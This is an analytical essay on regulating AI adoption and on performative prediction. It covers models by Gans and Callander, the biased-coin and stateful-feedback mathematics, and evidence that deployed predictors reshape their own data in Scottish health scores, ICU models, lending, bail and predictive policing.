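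The case for patience assumes, as Acemoglu and Lensman state, that people learn about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the case where harm shows up only in use. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, wider adoption in the first period makes people more likely to discover the harm before the second.

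Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 per period, does damage of 30 per period if it is harmful, and has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful. Adopting it everywhere loses 2 on average in the first period, but the regulator then learns whether it is harmful. Keeping it only if it is harmless is worth 6 on average in the second period. Even a regulator who expects a loss in the first period should therefore adopt AI, provided that adoption is reversible.

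Gans finds that if adoption cannot be reversed, the possibility of learning from use should make an optimistic regulator more cautious, since it must keep whatever it adopts now. The same possibility can lead a pessimistic regulator to adopt a little of the technology, because otherwise nobody would find out that it was safe.

Some harms are easier to study in a lab than others. Drug trials work reasonably well because a medicine acts on patients in a trial much as it will on later patients. Gans doubts that the same holds when people change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, a trial might show that chatbots make school assessment harder and discourage students, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. This doubt seems right for many social effects, but much less so for the ability to write malware, which testers can measure before release.

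In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), written for a general audience, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments, run while people can still limit the damage, rather than universal adoption. His model takes as given whether adoption can be undone, but it seems more likely that adoption becomes harder to undo as it spreads.

### Callander's race

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, agrees with Gans that people mostly learn about a technology by using it, and that they learn faster as the industry grows. But a growing industry also gains political power, which it can use to stop regulators from acting on what they have learned. Regulators therefore have to find out which rules they need before the industry is strong enough to block them. Collingridge had described control as becoming slow and costly over time, and Callander gives a political reason for this.

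According to Callander, an industry's political power depends on how many votes its workers and suppliers represent, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has, and whether its votes are in the places that decide elections. These do not grow in proportion to sales. A company with enormous revenue and few employees has money but not many votes. Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry as a warning, because its largest firms used their market valuations to make it the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

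The firms that grow first can also use their influence against competitors. If a newcomer threatens them with a different technical approach, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers can anticipate this, so they imitate the established approach and try to outdo the incumbents at it. The industry therefore explores fewer alternatives, and a regulator who later wants a safer design may find that nobody has developed one. Callander considers this worse than ordinary lock-in, in which a technology wins because its makers have had more practice. Buyers at least get a better product from that practice, but they gain nothing from lobbying for a standard.

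Callander proposes two remedies. The first is to give an independent agency authority over AI early, to keep market power from turning into political power. Legislatures can overrule an agency, but often only with a large majority. He asks how different American finance might look if Congress had created its Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s instead of after it. Even naming an existing agency in advance would help, because firms could no longer seek out the friendliest one. The industry might still capture the agency, so Callander thinks legislators should choose carefully whether lawyers, economists or engineers run it.

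His other remedy is to let the industry grow but shape how it grows. Regulators could keep the companies with the most money separate from those with many employees and a popular message, for instance by treating the developers of large models differently from the firms that build applications on them. Firms in a divided industry would lobby against each other, and they might tell legislators things about the technology that a united industry would keep quiet.

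This last hope fits awkwardly with Callander's earlier work. He reports that he and Li found that a more competitive market makes it harder for a policymaker to get information about harms from AI firms. Competition in lobbying may work differently from competition for customers, but he does not explain how a regulator could have the first without the second.

Callander's chapter also makes its argument without data, and it may make the race look more one-sided than it is. He lists public sympathy as a source of an industry's power, but an industry that harms people can lose that sympathy. Opponents can organise quickly even against something that would benefit most of the people it affects, as they did against the Medicare expansion of 1988. An industry may well be easier to regulate after a scandal than before it, even if it has grown.

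### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has made the best-known argument for the opposite policy, releasing AI early and in stages. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to experience the technology, adapt to it and put regulation in place. It added that it would change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and risks shifted. OpenAI earns money from these releases, but the argument does not depend on that. Gans makes a version of it in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* (Economic Policy), where he argues that the harm from misinformation, disrupted education and the replacement of workers is hard to assess without real use.

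Callander and OpenAI agree that people learn about AI by using it, but disagree about whether governments will still be able to act on that knowledge. In the invented example, they disagree about q, the probability that somebody blocks a withdrawal, which neither has measured. OpenAI's argument depends on q staying low while knowledge accumulates. Callander expects q to rise, because the users and revenue that produce the knowledge also give the industry political power.

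Releasing AI in stages would reduce the disagreement if each stage were small. But OpenAI's stages mainly limit how capable each model is, and a model with modest capabilities can still gain a huge number of users. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. By Callander's reasoning, that first stage could already have made later restrictions harder, even if the model was harmless. People would learn less from a release that was limited to a certain number of users and ended on a set date unless a regulator extended it, but the regulator would be freer to stop.

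Iterative deployment also works only if using the system produces evidence that people can trust. Suppose the agency in the example can withdraw the system at a cost of 5 but never finds out whether it is harmful. Over the two periods, the agency can expect 10 + 7 − 12 = 5 if it keeps the system and 10 − 5 = 5 if it withdraws it. Either way, it does no better than an agency that learns whether the system is harmful but cannot withdraw it.

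## The mathematics of predictions that change what they predict

A system's records can mislead an auditor even when they are complete and accurate, because the system's predictions may have changed the outcomes. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone, because people would react to any forecast with enough authority and reach, and their reactions would change the result.

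Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, date the first formal reply to 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote without a published forecast. Some supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so each point the forecast is above 50 lowers the candidate's share by a quarter of a point. A published forecast of 60 would be wrong, because the candidate would get 57.5, but a forecast of 58 would be correct.

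A forecast that remains accurate after it is published always exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. On a square graph with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. If a pollster forecasts that a candidate will win 58 per cent of the vote and the candidate does, the forecast is perfect, but nobody can tell from the result that the candidate would otherwise have won 60 per cent.

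### The distribution map

Machine-learning theorists mostly ignored this work. Their standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed source, regardless of the model trained on them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) replaced the fixed source with a *distribution map*, D(θ), where θ is the set of numbers that define a model and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying it.

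The map covers changes in both outcomes and what people report about themselves. If a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other applicants may change how they use their credit cards because they think it will improve their rating.

Theorists measure a model's errors with a *loss*, a number that is higher when predictions are worse. Perdomo and colleagues define the *performative risk* of a model as its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

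PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Finding such a model would require knowing what data every other model would produce. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data from its own deployment. An institution that deploys a stable model, collects new data and retrains will get the same model. In general, neither property implies the other.

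### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The chance of heads is

1/2 + μX + εθX

where μ is the bias that exists anyway and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect on the coin. The model predicts a chance of 1/2 + θX. Its loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

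Let μ and ε both be 0.2. A forecaster who starts with θ = 0 gives every toss a 50 per cent chance of heads. When X is +1, heads come up 70 per cent of the time, so ordinary training on these data gives θ = 0.2. But once the forecaster starts predicting 70 per cent, heads come up 74 per cent of the time. Retraining then gives 0.24, the next round gives 0.248, and the sequence settles at 0.25, where the predicted and actual chances of heads are both 75 per cent.

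The general formula for the stable model is μ/(1 − ε), which gives 0.25. The formula for the optimal model is μ/(1 − 2ε), which gives 0.333. One can check this from the performative risk, which in this example works out as

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

The risk is 0.1875 at the stable point and 0.1833 at the optimum, even though the optimal model is badly calibrated. When X is +1, it predicts heads 83 per cent of the time, but heads come up only 77 per cent of the time. Its exaggerated forecasts make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the risk by more than the exaggeration raises it.

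### What an auditor would find

Suppose an auditor receives every record from the years when the 0.25 model was in use, and the predictions match the results exactly. The auditor then runs a rival model on the same past cases, as auditors often do, to see whether it would have done better.

| Source of the data | Loss of the 0.25 model | Loss of the 0.333 model |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment of the 0.25 model | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
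| Deployment of the 0.333 model | 0.1792 | 0.1833 |

The rival looks worse on these records, with a loss of 0.1944 against 0.1875. It would also look worse if the institution had deployed it and the auditor had tested both models on the resulting data. The only fair comparison is between each model's loss on the data from its own deployment, where the rival does better, with 0.1833 against 0.1875. The auditor can't make that comparison with records from only one deployment.

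Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that data collected at a stable point give no sign that a better model might exist, and they compare such a point to an echo chamber. Anyone can check whether a model is stable by collecting current data, retraining, and seeing whether the new model is better. No similar check exists for optimality, because current data do not generally show how another model would perform once people reacted to it.

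In the coin example, the files have no gaps, and a larger sample from the same deployment would not help. The hypothetical benefits agency's case files did have gaps, but checking a random sample of claims would have fixed that problem.

An auditor can do better with records from before the model settled. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that in simple cases like this one, three successive models are enough to calculate how strongly predictions affect outcomes. The coin's forecaster predicted 0, then 0.2, then 0.24. The second change was a fifth of the first, so ε is 0.2, and the auditor can calculate the optimum from that. Records from after the model settled at 0.25 can't be used this way because they contain no changes to compare. The method also fails if the world was changing for other reasons at the time, as it usually is.

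An agency that deletes its early models and their data may destroy its best evidence of the models' influence. It should also record each prediction alongside the outcome. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, researchers who have both predictions and outcomes can sometimes separate a prediction's effect from everything else, for instance if the institution added some randomness to its predictions. They generally cannot do so if each prediction is a continuous score determined entirely by the person's features, as many risk scores are.

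In the coin example, the stable model's loss is only about 2 per cent higher than the optimal model's. How much an auditor should worry about a real system depends on how strongly people react to it, which researchers have measured in only a few cases.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Each symbol describes a condition:

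- **Sensitivity (ε)** is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by earth mover's distance. If each distribution were a pile of earth, this would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other.
- **Strong convexity (γ)** is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. When the curve is steep, one model is clearly best, and a small change in the data can't move that best model very far.
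- **Smoothness (β)** is how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model change. A low value rules out abrupt jumps.

If an institution changes its model by one unit, the data move by at most ε, and the best model for those data moves by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, each correction is smaller than the one before. In the coin example, each round of retraining cuts the distance to the stable point to a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.05, then 0.01, then 0.002.

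Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions does not hold. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when an app puts the chance of a jam at half or more, and all take it otherwise. If the app predicts 1, the road stays empty, so the app retrains and predicts 0. Everyone then takes the road and jams it, and retraining returns the prediction to 1. No stable prediction exists. The app's best option is to predict exactly one half every time.

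When the conditions hold and the loss does not change too fast with the data, the stable and optimal models are close together, and closer still if people react weakly to the model. An auditor who trusts a stable model then makes only a small mistake. But in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) point to worst cases in which a stable solution has the highest possible performative risk. They also note that the two most common losses in machine learning are not strongly convex in the required sense unless the developer adds a penalty for large parameters.

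The condition on ε is also hard to check for a real system. To observe a distribution map, an institution would have to deploy many different models on real people and record the results, which could be expensive or unethical. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues wrote in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that they knew of no study that had collected such a dataset. Researchers mostly test their methods on simulated data, or on real data with a simulated reaction added.

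### Learning and steering

An institution can lower its performative risk by *learning*, which means fitting its model better to the existing data, or by *steering*, which means changing the data to make them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two by considering a new model's loss on the old data, and then how much that loss changes once people have reacted to the model.

In the coin example, moving the prediction from 0.25 to 0.333 raises the loss on the old data by 0.0069, but the resulting change in the coin's behaviour lowers the loss by 0.0111, for a net fall of 0.0042. All of the improvement comes from steering the coin's behaviour. A video platform steers when it predicts that somebody will like a video and gets them to watch it by displaying it prominently.

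"Optimal" is therefore a little misleading, since it describes only the institution's prediction errors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work on people who change their features to get a better score. If a modeller assumes that everyone does this perfectly rationally, the resulting optimal rule places the greatest burden on them of any rule in a broad class.

Sometimes an institution wants its predictions to fail. American schools use early-warning systems to find students who may not graduate, so that staff can help them. If the help works, a student correctly identified as at risk graduates, and the prediction counts as an error. A legislature that judged such a system by its accuracy could abolish it even though it was helping students graduate.

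How far an institution can steer people depends on its position. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this called *performative power*, which they introduced with Meena Jagadeesan in 2022. A firm's performative power is the largest average change it could make to people's data through any one action, compared with leaving things as they are. If a video platform could reorder its recommendations in two ways, one changing people's daily viewing by 3 minutes on average and the other by 10, its power over viewing time would be 10 minutes.

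A firm with no performative power can learn to predict people's behaviour but cannot steer it. Economists similarly distinguish a seller who has to accept the market price from one who can set it. In a simple economic model, Hardt and colleagues found that performative power is greatest for a monopoly, increases when predictions are personalised, and decreases when users have alternatives. Two firms in the model that offer perfectly interchangeable services have none.

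This measure was meant for competition regulators, and researchers have since applied it to online search. It also seems to suit public agencies. People claiming a government benefit cannot switch to another provider the way users of a navigation app can. A benefits agency's model could therefore affect its own data more than a private firm's model would, even if the agency did not intend to steer anyone.

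### Whether the old data come back

Perdomo and colleagues also assume, in using the distribution map, that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that, under this assumption, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first. If the coin's forecaster returned to θ = 0 after ten years at 0.25, the chance of heads would immediately fall from 75 per cent back to 70.

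Theorists call such a model *stateless* because past events have no effect on it. This is a serious limitation for studying lasting effects. An agency in a stateless model can have misleading evidence, but it can always return to its starting point.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, dropped the assumption. In their version, new data depend on the deployed model and on what the data were like before:

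d′ = Tr(d; θ)

Here d is the current distribution of the data, d′ is the next one, and Tr is a *transition map*. In one special case, a fixed share δ of the old data gives way each round to data that reflect the current model:

d′ = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ)

Setting δ = 1 gives the stateless model again. With δ = 0.1, the coin adjusts slowly. If the forecaster goes back to θ = 0 from the stable point, heads fall from 75 per cent to 74.5 after one round and to about 72.4 after seven. It takes 22 rounds to remove nine-tenths of the old model's influence. This hardly matters if a round is a day, but if a round is a year, a government that withdraws a model will find the model's effects in the data for two decades.

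Brown and colleagues proved that the data eventually return if any change in the model or the existing data leads to a strictly smaller change in the next round's data. Each model then has exactly one long-run distribution, and repeated use of the model leads there from any starting point, so reversal is still complete, though slower.

The condition fails if the data can change in only one direction, as with a coin whose bias can rise in response to forecasts but never fall. Once heads come up 75 per cent of the time, they will keep doing so even if the forecaster returns to θ = 0 and waits forever. The formula d′ = Tr(d; θ) can describe such a coin, but the theorem does not cover it. Some effects of AI on people may also be irreversible. For example, a student who leaves school because of a bad prediction may not come back when the school deletes the model.

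Memory also makes it harder to know when to evaluate a system. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the basic theory does not specify how long people take to adapt. Traffic may settle within hours of a change to a navigation system, while loan applicants may need years to learn how a new credit model works. If a legislature reviews a model after twelve months, people may still be adjusting to it.

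People also adjust at different speeds. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants who had identical finances but heard about each new credit model at different times. When the lender retrained every round, the best-informed group received 2.4 per cent more favourable predictions than the worst-informed over the first ten rounds. Waiting for everyone to catch up before retraining reduced the difference only slightly, to 2.1 per cent.

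### Retraining without assumptions about people

Much of the early theory held only if people reacted weakly and smoothly to predictions. Farina and Perdomo removed that requirement in November 2026. Their theorem covers any training method with *no regret*, meaning its average loss over a long run is no worse than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a model in small steps, has this property for convex losses. So does retraining on all the data collected so far, if the loss is strongly convex.

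Farina and Perdomo proved that such methods approach stability no matter how people react. In the congested road example, an app that retrains only on its latest data alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. If it retrains on its whole history, its predictions approach one half, which is also the optimum in this case.

In this result, a random mixture of all the models used along the way becomes stable, but any single one of them may not. To deploy the mixture, an institution would have to pick one of the models at random for each prediction. When people react strongly to predictions, a single stable model may not exist, and even if one does, there may be no known efficient way to find it.

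Farina and Perdomo take this as good news because it helps to explain why ordinary training methods do not usually cause runaway feedback, but the news is more mixed for auditors. They prove a similar result for data that depend on the whole history of deployments. An auditor who pooled all the records from a long deployment and tested every alternative model of the same type would find, on average, almost no improvement over what the institution did, even if a different choice at the start would have led to much better results. A different type of model might still do better on the records, for example one that used new information about each person.

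### Changing people while learning from them

In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues studied what an institution can conclude from a sample of people whom its model has already affected, as when an agency tries a model in one region before using it everywhere. They found that the more the model changes the people in the sample, the weaker the guarantee that it will work on anyone else.

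Rodemann and colleagues illustrated this with German employment records for 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012. Job centres may use a model to predict who will stay unemployed and offer those people training, which makes the prediction less likely to come true. Within 14 days, 1,816 of the people in the records, or 3 per cent, had changed in at least one recorded feature. If a model's decisions had caused those changes, its loss on the wider population could exceed its loss on the sample by up to 0.30, at 95 per cent confidence. Sampling uncertainty accounted for only 0.01 of that, and the 3 per cent who had changed accounted for the rest.

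A margin of 0.30 is very wide, given that a model that gave everyone a 50 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.69 on the same scale. But the margin is an upper limit that has to hold for almost any reaction, so the true error could be far smaller. The exercise was also only an illustration, because a real test would need records of past predictions, which institutions seldom keep.

A bigger sample makes the guarantee exact only if the share of people who change their behaviour also shrinks towards zero. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite. For example, drivers in a trial of a navigation app might trust its advice while drivers elsewhere avoid the roads it recommends. A pilot can therefore go well and still be a poor guide to full deployment, which gives some support to Gans's doubts about studying behavioural effects in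 a lab.

Rodemann and colleagues advise institutions to keep both the first model and the data from later rounds. The first model has the strongest guarantee because it was trained before anyone had reacted. The later data are worse for training but better for estimating how many people react.

### Strong feedback and language models

Hardt examines what happens when a model's influence is much stronger than anything else in the data. Suppose the time people spend watching a video depends 10 per cent on its quality and 90 per cent on the platform's own prediction, because the platform promotes videos that it expects to do well. Hardt shows that repeated retraining moves the predictions towards quality, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each round. If the feedback is stronger still, retraining can make the predictions more and more extreme, but a large enough penalty on extreme predictions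 prevents this. The platform then recovers the correct ranking of the videos, though not the correct viewing times.

This result is encouraging, but it depends on the feedback being equally strong for everyone. Suppose staff would record fraud in 2 per cent of claims from each of two groups if no score existed. In the first group, the score has no effect on the records. In the second, staff look harder and record another half a percentage point of fraud for each point predicted. With retraining, the predictions settle at 2 per cent for the first group and 4 per cent for the second. Both predictions match the records, and the second group looks twice as fraudulent. Hardt's equations allow for such differences, and they show that the stable predictions can then produce a different ranking from the underlying one.

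Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models, which developers increasingly train on text that earlier models wrote. Some researchers have warned that this could cause *model collapse*, in which models gradually lose parts of the original distribution of human text. In Hardt's analysis, a fixed share of fresh human text in every round is enough to prevent it. If the share is 10 per cent, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth each round. With no fresh text, the model keeps all its original errors but does not get worse.

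Convergence is much slower if developers also keep all the old generated text. If a tenth of each new batch is human-written, halving the gap eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed, so a developer might never notice the model improving.

Hardt assumes that each model has unlimited training data and fits it perfectly. Real models train on finite samples, from which rare phrases can disappear by chance. The analysis also needs a source of human text that models have not influenced. People who use chatbots every day may start to write like them, in which case even text they wrote themselves would no longer be the fixed reference that the proof requires. Large collections of text from before chatbots avoid this problem, but nobody can produce new ones.

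### Budgets, laws and interests

In most versions of these theories, an institution can deploy any model in any round at no cost. Some researchers account for the cost of each new deployment, but mainly to decide how often the institution should retrain.

The cost of switching models might reasonably lead an agency to keep the stable model over the optimal one, even if it knew the whole distribution map. Suppose that in the coin example every 0.001 of loss costs the agency £100,000 a year. Moving to the optimal model would save it about £417,000 a year. If a new contract and staff training cost £5 million, the agency would need about 12 years to recover the money.

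Laws can also restrict which models an agency may choose, or which data it may keep to compare them. A privacy rule that made an agency delete its old records would remove the evidence from before the model stabilized. The mathematics also leaves out people who have an interest in a particular answer. A vendor might truthfully tell a committee that its model beats every rival on five years of records, without mentioning that the model helped produce those records.

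The theory also has no natural way to describe abolishing a predictor. Setting θ to zero in the coin example leaves a forecaster who still predicts a 50 per cent chance of heads. If a benefits agency abolished its fraud score, officers would have to go back to reading claims themselves, and the data would depend on how many officers the agency could hire and how well they did the work.

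## Evidence that deployed predictors alter the data used to judge them

Scotland's health service gives about 80 per cent of the population a score from 1 to 99 for how likely they are to need emergency hospital care in the next year. Family doctors can look up this score, called SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), and arrange extra care for patients who seem to be at high risk. Version 3 reached family doctors in 2012–13, and Public Health Scotland has run the same formula every month since.

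Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) describe version 4 of the tool in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*. They trained it on the 2013–18 health records of about 4.8 million people, whose doctors could already see version 3's predictions.

Suppose version 3 of SPARRA estimates a patient's risk at 50 per cent. The doctor arranges home visits, which cut the risk to 30 per cent, and version 4 learns from the records of such patients that their risk is 30 per cent. If version 4 replaces version 3, the doctor sees a 30 per cent risk and stops the visits, and the risk returns to 50 per cent. This problem mostly did not affect version 3, because earlier versions covered less than 30 per cent of the population.

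Liley and colleagues propose showing doctors whichever of the two scores is higher. The patient in the example would keep the score of 50 and might keep the home visits. The combined score ranks patients slightly less well than version 4 alone, and its percentages are a little less accurate.

But Scotland would have to keep running a formula from 2012 even though it already has a better one. By the same reasoning, a version 5 trained on data from those years would have to run alongside both earlier versions, and adding more scores to the comparison can raise the displayed number but never lower it. The health service would depend on the old model because its effects are in the data, even if no vendor or manager wanted to keep it.

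### How much the Scottish score changed

Nobody has measured how much version 3 changed admissions. Liley and colleagues infer the danger from how doctors can use the score, and note that they cannot observe Scottish medicine without it. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) reports that doctors once had a reason to act on the score, because they received incentives to review patients who scored between 40 and 60.

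The available evidence is mixed. Thoma and colleagues found that version 3's percentages still matched admissions fairly well in data from 2016–17. If doctors had prevented a large share of the admissions it predicted, those percentages should have been too high by then, unless something else was increasing admissions. But version 4 was more accurate than version 3, particularly where the actual risk was about 50 per cent, within the range doctors were encouraged to review. That difference could be an effect of their reviews, or version 3 may simply have been a cruder model.

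The comparison between the versions has the same weakness. Among the 50,000 people whom version 4 rated most at risk, about 4,000 more had an emergency admission than among version 3's top 50,000. But if doctors kept some of the patients on version 3's list out of hospital, that would make version 3 look less accurate.

Such scores may not reduce admissions. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial of a similar score in South Wales, with 32 practices and 230,099 patients. Every practice eventually got the software, in random order. Once practices had it, emergency admissions rose by 1 per cent, days in hospital by 3 per cent, and health service costs by £76 per patient per year.

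Practices in the trial also got training and, once they had the software, had to identify and review high-risk patients to earn certain payments, so the trial tested more than the effect of displaying a risk score. The result for the patients most at risk depends on the method of analysis. Their average number of admissions fell slightly, but admissions rose in the main analysis, which used a logarithmic scale that gives less weight to a few people with very many admissions.

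If the Scottish score had raised admissions among the people it flagged, version 4 would overestimate their risk, and showing the higher of two scores would not correct this. Kingston, Snooks and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, report that Wales halted its planned national roll-out because of the trial. A government can still change course easily if it tests the tool before most practices have it.

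Scotland's plans are unclear. Thoma and colleagues expected version 4 to be in use by 2024. The Vallejos Group's web page *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, by the team that developed version 4, still described its deployment as coming soon in a copy from April 2026. The page describes version 4 as a replacement for version 3 and does not mention the rule of showing the higher score. Public Health Scotland does not seem to have announced that either version 4 or the rule is in use.

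A holdout would avoid the need to keep the old formula. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) explains the trade-off in choosing its size, using a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout would get ordinary care without a score, so some who needed aspirin would miss it. But if the holdout were too small, the updated score would be inaccurate for all later patients.

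*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) finds hold-out sets easier to defend for SPARRA than for an alarm that checks hospital patients for sepsis every 15 minutes. A SPARRA score is one small factor in a decision about the coming year, while withholding a sepsis alarm could kill someone who is too ill to consent to the experiment. People are also harder to recruit into a hold-out set once they like a tool, as the AI evaluator METR found when programmers were unwilling to work without AI.

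### Retraining in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used records from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate how a deployed model alters later data. They divided the records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict which patients would die. To simulate staff using the model in the next period, they changed some deaths to survivals, as if its warnings had saved those patients. They then retrained the model on the altered records.

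Each model had to catch 90 per cent of deaths, but its *specificity*, the share of survivors for whom it correctly raises no alarm, fell. When only 5 per cent of correct alarms saved a life, one round of retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, which means 730 false alarms among 1,000 survivors instead of 560. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports that, in the version published in 2023, the model lost between 9 and 39 per cent of its specificity after one retraining.

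Part of this loss may come from simulated neglect rather than from saved patients. The simulation turned 1 per cent of the patients whom the model correctly judged safe into deaths, however often the alarms worked. Once some deaths occur among patients who look healthy, a model that must catch 90 per cent of deaths has to flag far more people. This might be why specificity, averaged over all rounds, fell only from 0.48 to 0.41 when the share of correct alarms that saved a life rose from 5 to 50 per cent. With no intervention, it was 0.60.

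One model can also distort the data used to build another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used a model to prevent kidney injury and later built its first model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney alarms prevented the injury, the later model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. A mortality model could therefore be worse because of software built for another purpose, and people evaluating it might not think to check for that software.

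Two fixes each helped: marking the patients whom a prediction had affected, and leaving them out of the training data. Neither fully restored the retrained model's specificity, and both require hospitals to record when staff acted on a prediction. In University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start doing so promptly.

Leaving a model without retraining also carries risks. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Over six years, the model would score an admitted patient higher than a non-admitted one 87.5 per cent of the time without retraining, and 89.3 per cent of the time with retraining every six months. Conditions change for reasons unrelated to the model, especially during a pandemic,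 so a hospital may have to choose between outdated data and data that its own model has altered.

Some predictions cause the outcomes they predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case involving a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. Doctors decide not to offer it to anyone with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance, so none of them gets the machine and they die. After retraining, the model puts their chance at zero. Even if the machines have improved in the meantime, the hospital has no data from treated patients like these that would show it.

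Balcarcel and colleagues favour trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or units to use a model, though they concede that the model may be out of date by the time the results are available. They also want developers to predict how patients would fare under each possible treatment, which requires either trial data or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

Hospital data can be ambiguous in the way this theory predicts. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) tracked a model that predicted readmissions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from 2018 to 2022. In the last year, actual readmissions may have begun to fall below the number predicted. They point out that this could mean the hospital was getting better at keeping patients well or the model was getting worse.

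### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Suppose a model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 5 per cent of those 600 default. The default rate among the other 400 might have been 6 per cent or 30 per cent, and the lender's records would be the same. SPARRA may have changed patients' outcomes, but refused loans have no repayment outcome at all, so retraining on the approved applicants cannot reveal whether the model was wrong about the rest.

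Lenders often estimate how refused applicants would have repaid by looking at approved applicants who seem similar on paper. This works only if the two groups really are alike, but the lender had some reason to treat them differently. A more reliable method is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. If 100 of them borrow £1,000 each and 30 repay nothing, the lender loses £30,000 but learns how good its refusals are.

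Courts cannot easily release defendants at random, but differences between judges can serve a similar purpose. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail in New York City, where some judges release many more defendants than other judges do in similar cases. Defendants released by lenient judges give some idea of how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. If every judge followed the same risk score, these differences would largely disappear, and much of the evidence for checking the score would be lost. An agency that introduces a model to make decisions consistent should therefore expect to need a deliberate holdout.

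### Predictive policing

Police find much of their data by looking for crime, so a model used to decide where they look also affects what they record. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published policing algorithm to police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. Estimates based on a national survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but officers following the algorithm would have gone mainly to poorer, non-white neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white ones.

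Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime in the targeted places by 20 per cent. As the algorithm processed these new records, it rated those places as more and more likely to have crime.

Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues explained the mechanism in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) with a version of the urn model used to illustrate increasing returns. Balls of two colours stand for recorded crimes in two districts. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to go, and they add one of the same colour if they find a crime there. If one district has even slightly more crime, the police eventually spend nearly all their time in it. If both have the same amount, the way police time is split depends on luck in the early draws.

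They also found that the process can be corrected by giving a crime less weight when police were more likely to be there to find it. Suppose officers go to district A on 80 per cent of days and to district B on 20 per cent. The police then add a crime found in A to the urn with a probability of 0.2, and a crime found in B with a probability of 0.8. Since 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8, the patrol pattern cancels out and the new balls reflect the true crime rates. A force can do this only if it records where it sent officers as well as what they found. Including crimes that residents report slows the runaway process but does not stop it in this model.

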